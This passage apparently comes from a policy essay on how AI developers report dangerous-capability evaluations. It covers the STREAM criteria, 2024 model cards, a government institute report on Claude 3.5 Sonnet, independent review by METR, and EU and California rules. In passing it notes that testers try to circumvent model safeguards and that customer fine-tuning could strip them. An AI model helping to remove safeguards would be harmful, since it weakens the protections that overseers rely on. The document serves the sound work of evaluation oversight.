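Their review was wrong on at least one point. They wrote that Anthropic did not report results with safeguards for Claude 3 and 3.5, but the Claude 3 card did so for its biology trial with people. Their minimum standard also seems too weak, because it would let a developer disclose only whether a model had crossed thresholds set in advance. They cited Anthropic as the example to follow, but its June 2024 addendum roughly met that standard and gave readers no score or threshold to check.

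### STREAM

The most detailed proposal is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025). It sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, three of which are about elicitation. The team consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies to develop them. A report earns one point for fully satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting the minimum, and nothing otherwise.

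| What to report | Minimum, for half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested, whether any was identical to the released model, and whether each had full or reduced safeguards | If the developer tested only other versions, an estimate of how their capabilities differ from the released model's |
| Safeguards and adaptations | Which safeguards were active in each test, and whether testers tried to get around them | How rigorous those attempts were, for example in hours, or why there were none; how far refusals affected the results, where relevant |
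| Elicitation techniques | A list covering prompting, sampling (such as best-of-n), tools, scaffolding and any fine-tuning | A detailed description, including the fine-tuning data, how testers designed the prompts, limits on time or tokens, and settings such as temperature |

A developer that tested the released model earns full credit on the first criterion by meeting only the minimum. It can also leave out sensitive details without losing points if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes a statement from that body.

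Some other criteria help readers judge elicitation. For full credit, a developer must state which scores would show that a dangerous capability was present or absent, and whether it chose them before testing. It must also report how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about what the results meant. If OpenAI had met these criteria for GPT-4o, readers would have learned from the card how tight the schedule was.

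Developers should also report how scores changed under different test conditions, or state that they didn't vary the conditions. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a model scores 47% with the standard set-up and 53% with additional scaffolding. It scores 64% when it also gets more time and tokens and the best of five answers is counted. A reader can see that the standard score was not close to the model's limit. But the last step changes both the resource limits and the number of answers, so a reader can't tell which change produced the gain.

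STREAM covers only how well developers report their tests. A developer could describe bad elicitation clearly and score full marks, which is why McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. The score measures whether a report gives readers enough information to judge the testing themselves.

### The 2024 documents side by side

The table lists the main facts about each model's dangerous-capability tests. A dash means no claim is made either way.

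| | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Before and after mitigations; often not labeled by test | Before and after mitigations; an earlier checkpoint, according to an employee | Several snapshots, one very close to release | After mitigations | 70B and 405B; safeguards unclear in the weapons trial |
| Helpful-only variant | In the biology trial | Results without mitigations | "Lower-refusal" version | None listed | In the phishing test |
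| Fine-tuning | "Where relevant"; no details | Custom post-training; no details | Used examples from an earlier Claude in two areas | — | None for hacking |
| Scaffolding | Kali Linux tools; public scaffolds for coding | Agentless for coding | Relevant tools; "likely far from optimal" | Terminal and text-only browser | Command loop for attacks; plain prompt for exploits |
| Attempts | 1 to 100, depending on the test | — | 10 per autonomy task, sometimes fewer | — | 43 autonomous attack runs |
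| Time or token budget | 30 rounds of tool use for hacking | — | Several rounds of testing; no amounts | A few weeks of extra work, mentioned in a talk | 1 hour with the model for hacking; 6 hours for weapons planning |
| Failure analysis | Causes named but not counted | By METR: about 70% probably spurious | Causes named but not counted | Milestones and bits of assistance, developed on Gemini 1.0 | Limitations listed for each test |

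STREAM appeared in August 2025, so none of the developers could have followed it in their 2024 cards. Using it for hacking and autonomy also goes beyond its focus on chemistry and biology, although McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend. The comparison still shows what information readers lacked in 2024, but the omissions were not violations of the standard.

GPT-4o's test of tacit biological knowledge would probably fall short of the minimum on elicitation, because OpenAI disclosed that it took a consensus of ten answers but not which version it tested or how it prompted the model. For o1, the main problem is which version was tested. An OpenAI employee said the company had tested an earlier checkpoint than the one it released. If that is right, full credit would have required an estimate of how much better the released model was.

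Under STREAM, only information in the model report itself counts. Google would therefore lose credit for scattering its information across several documents and a talk. Anthropic would too, because its most candid statements about Opus were in a separate report, not the March card.

A reporting score can mislead readers about how much effort went into elicitation. Meta would earn credit for disclosing how little elicitation its hacking tests involved, while OpenAI would earn less for its vague phrase about custom training, even if OpenAI's testers worked harder.

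The row on time and tokens has the least information. Developers often reported how long the model or the test participants had, but seldom how long the testers spent trying to improve the set-up. Developers could add that in one sentence, and it would help readers tell a serious attempt from a quick one.

### Two rankings that disagree

In September 2024, Stein-Perlman ranked Google DeepMind first, then OpenAI, with Anthropic level with OpenAI or slightly behind. He placed Meta far below these three, and every other developer well below Meta. He thought DeepMind was the best at covering different threats and at sharing its methods and results, but the worst of the top three at giving outsiders access before release.

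He endorsed the ranking only weakly and noted that reasonable people disagreed with it. He had left out the quality of individual tests because he hadn't worked out which were good. He thought that test quality and elicitation work that outsiders couldn't see might together matter more than everything he had compared. His ranking also came before the full o1 card and before Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques.

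*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, FAR.AI's review the following year, favored OpenAI, whose o1 card gave detailed results from before and after mitigations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. It criticized Google for testing only finished versions of Gemini 1.5. Google let customers fine-tune the model through its cloud service without restricting the data they used, so according to the review, they could trivially remove the safeguards. A test of the safeguarded version would then reveal little about what those customers could do.

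The two rankings measure different things. An outside team could learn more from DeepMind, because it could take the published tasks and try to beat DeepMind's scores. The o1 card was more useful for judging whether refusals had hidden a capability. Neither ranking shows which company's elicitation was best, because nobody outside the companies had seen enough of it.

### What the government institutes published in 2024

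Developers in 2024 had no detailed standard to follow, but a report from that November shows how much they could have published. In it, the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) describe the tests they ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet during a limited period of access before its release.

The report identifies the exact version of every model. It describes the agent as a simple loop in which the model reasons, proposes an action, sees the result and continues. It also lists the tools in each field. The testers ran preliminary tests on practice tasks, read the results by hand, and adjusted the prompts and environments before running the full set. They set the temperature to 1 because that setting had done best in simple trials.

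In the US institute's hacking tests, Sonnet had ten attempts at each of 40 public challenges, with up to 100 messages per attempt. It solved 32.5% of the challenges at least once, compared with 35% for the best of the other models tested. Results for each challenge show that Sonnet solved eight on every attempt, five on some attempts, and 27 on none. A better scaffold could help it solve the five more reliably without changing the 32.5% figure, which would rise only if it solved some of the 27. Anthropic did not publish a similar breakdown for Opus's five autonomy tasks.

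The US institute also checked whether the message limit had reduced the model's success rate. Cutting the limit from 100 to 50 would have lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, so raising it above 100 would probably have made little difference with the same agent. In biology, a Python interpreter significantly improved Sonnet's answers about DNA and protein sequences but had no clear effect on questions about cloning. Readers can use comparisons like these to see which parts of the set-up affected the results.

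The UK institute also reported its mistakes. A tool had been timing out, and the agent mishandled a setting that contained the name of its target. Fixing these problems raised performance. In some runs the agent found the answer but submitted it in the wrong format because the instructions were ambiguous, so staff counted those runs as successes. Both the fixes and the rescoring follow METR's advice on spurious failures. When Sonnet failed certain challenges, testers gave it hints or stepped in to see how much help it needed. On one challenge, it couldn't write a working exploit even after they supplied the strategy and some skeleton code, which is better evidence of a real limit than more failures without help would have been.

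The institutes acknowledged that they had tried only one type of agent on the hacking tasks and had spent much less on each task than hiring a person would cost. They expected users to find better techniques.

Publishing such details was easier for them than for a developer in some respects. They had no product to protect, their agent was too simple to be worth hiding, and many of their tests were already public. The UK institute also withheld all its biology results. But in most cases the exact version, the number of attempts, the limits and the per-task results reveal neither trade secrets nor dangerous knowledge, so a developer could have published them in 2024.

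### The objections to disclosure

Developers can fairly cite commercial secrecy for keeping code and training data private, but it is a weak reason to leave out basic facts. Stein-Perlman thought secrecy was barely a concern in 2024 because the techniques in the companies' dangerous-capability tests seemed quite basic. That may have changed as developers have built more elaborate agents. A developer that wanted to keep its methods private could still use his comparison with a public scaffold.

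Publishing a working jailbreak or a set of questions about enhancing a pathogen could help an attacker, and published test questions may end up in a future model's training data, which would spoil the test. McCaslin and colleagues let developers redact most of an example question, provided readers can still see how complex it is. Their elicitation criteria cover very little that is dangerous to publish. The main exceptions are the methods testers use to defeat safeguards and perhaps some fine-tuning data.

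The objection about time applies more to testing than to reporting. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies test models on aggressive commercial schedules, which makes errors more likely. They found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria, and they wrote a three-page template to save developers time. METR's procedure is much more demanding, since someone has to read and explain every failed run in the final test. Stein-Perlman made the same distinction in his 2025 follow-up, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He thought companies should find it easy to report and explain their results, but accepted that better elicitation and firm accountability would take more effort.

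The shortage of qualified reviewers is harder to solve. In October 2024, a critic of Anthropic's revised policy called for strong outside auditing. An Anthropic employee replied that he knew of no third party able to do it, and that Anthropic was funding new evaluators to help change this. The critic answered that METR was interested in trying, but had previously lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation and had worked under a confidentiality agreement.

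A METR employee then joined the discussion and agreed with part of each side's case. The employee said METR couldn't promise thorough tests of every leading developer's models at short notice, and didn't want to discourage others from setting up competing organizations. But the employee thought the companies' unwillingness to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity, especially for work that needed few staff, such as commenting on a company's test plans, going through a checklist of good practice, or placing a METR employee inside the company to observe. The employee added that if METR had a formal arrangement and lacked the staff to run a test, it would probably want to make clear that the company wasn't to blame.

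I think METR had the stronger argument in this exchange on elicitation. Running a full evaluation takes a skilled team several weeks, but a competent reviewer could read a sample of failed runs and the record of what the testers had tried in much less time. A shortage of people who can run full evaluations therefore doesn't excuse a company from arranging this kind of review.

### Private review with a public statement

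The natural compromise is to let an independent reviewer see the sensitive details privately and publish an assessment of them. METR's transcript review and STREAM's allowance for sensitive details both work this way. FAR.AI proposes going further by giving government institutes the pre-mitigation model so they could run their own tests.

The value of such a statement depends on its wording. If a government institute confirms only that it received the details, readers learn only that the details exist. If it confirms that it read the transcripts and knows of no easy way to raise the scores substantially, it is making METR's declaration on its own authority, and readers have a reason to trust the finding. Readers also need to know how much access and time the reviewer had, and whether the company could stop it from publishing criticism.

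Reviews of this kind have become more common. In October 2025, METR published a summary of its review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments, with its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up. In 2026, it reviewed the section of Anthropic's risk report about automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* contains no complaint about how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but recommends improving the staff survey with a larger sample and more detailed answer options. METR wrote one review of the report as it stood in April and another that allowed for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could see what difference the changes made.

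According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint report on risk, along with non-public information, including how they used the models internally. Two years after the exchange about auditing, these four developers had shown that they could grant such access, although a periodic joint report is not a review of the elicitation behind every release.

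### What the law now requires

These were all suggestions when the 2024 cards came out. That year, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms. It did not explicitly require results from before and after mitigations, and the governor vetoed it. The second draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI did call for model reports to compare a model's risk "both with and without safety and security mitigations".

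The EU published the final code in July 2025. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security commit to state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what realistic attackers could achieve. In their model reports, they must describe how they elicited the model's capabilities and how they ran and scored the tests, and include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show by other means that they meet the AI Act's duties. The full reports go to the EU's AI Office. Companies have to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks, so most of the new detail about elicitation may never reach the public.

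California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, relies more on publication. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger public safety, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law sets no standard for elicitation and doesn't specify how much of the test set-up a summary must include, so a developer could comply while leaving out most of what STREAM covers. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that claimed to have tested a model thoroughly when it hadn't could now face a civil penalty.
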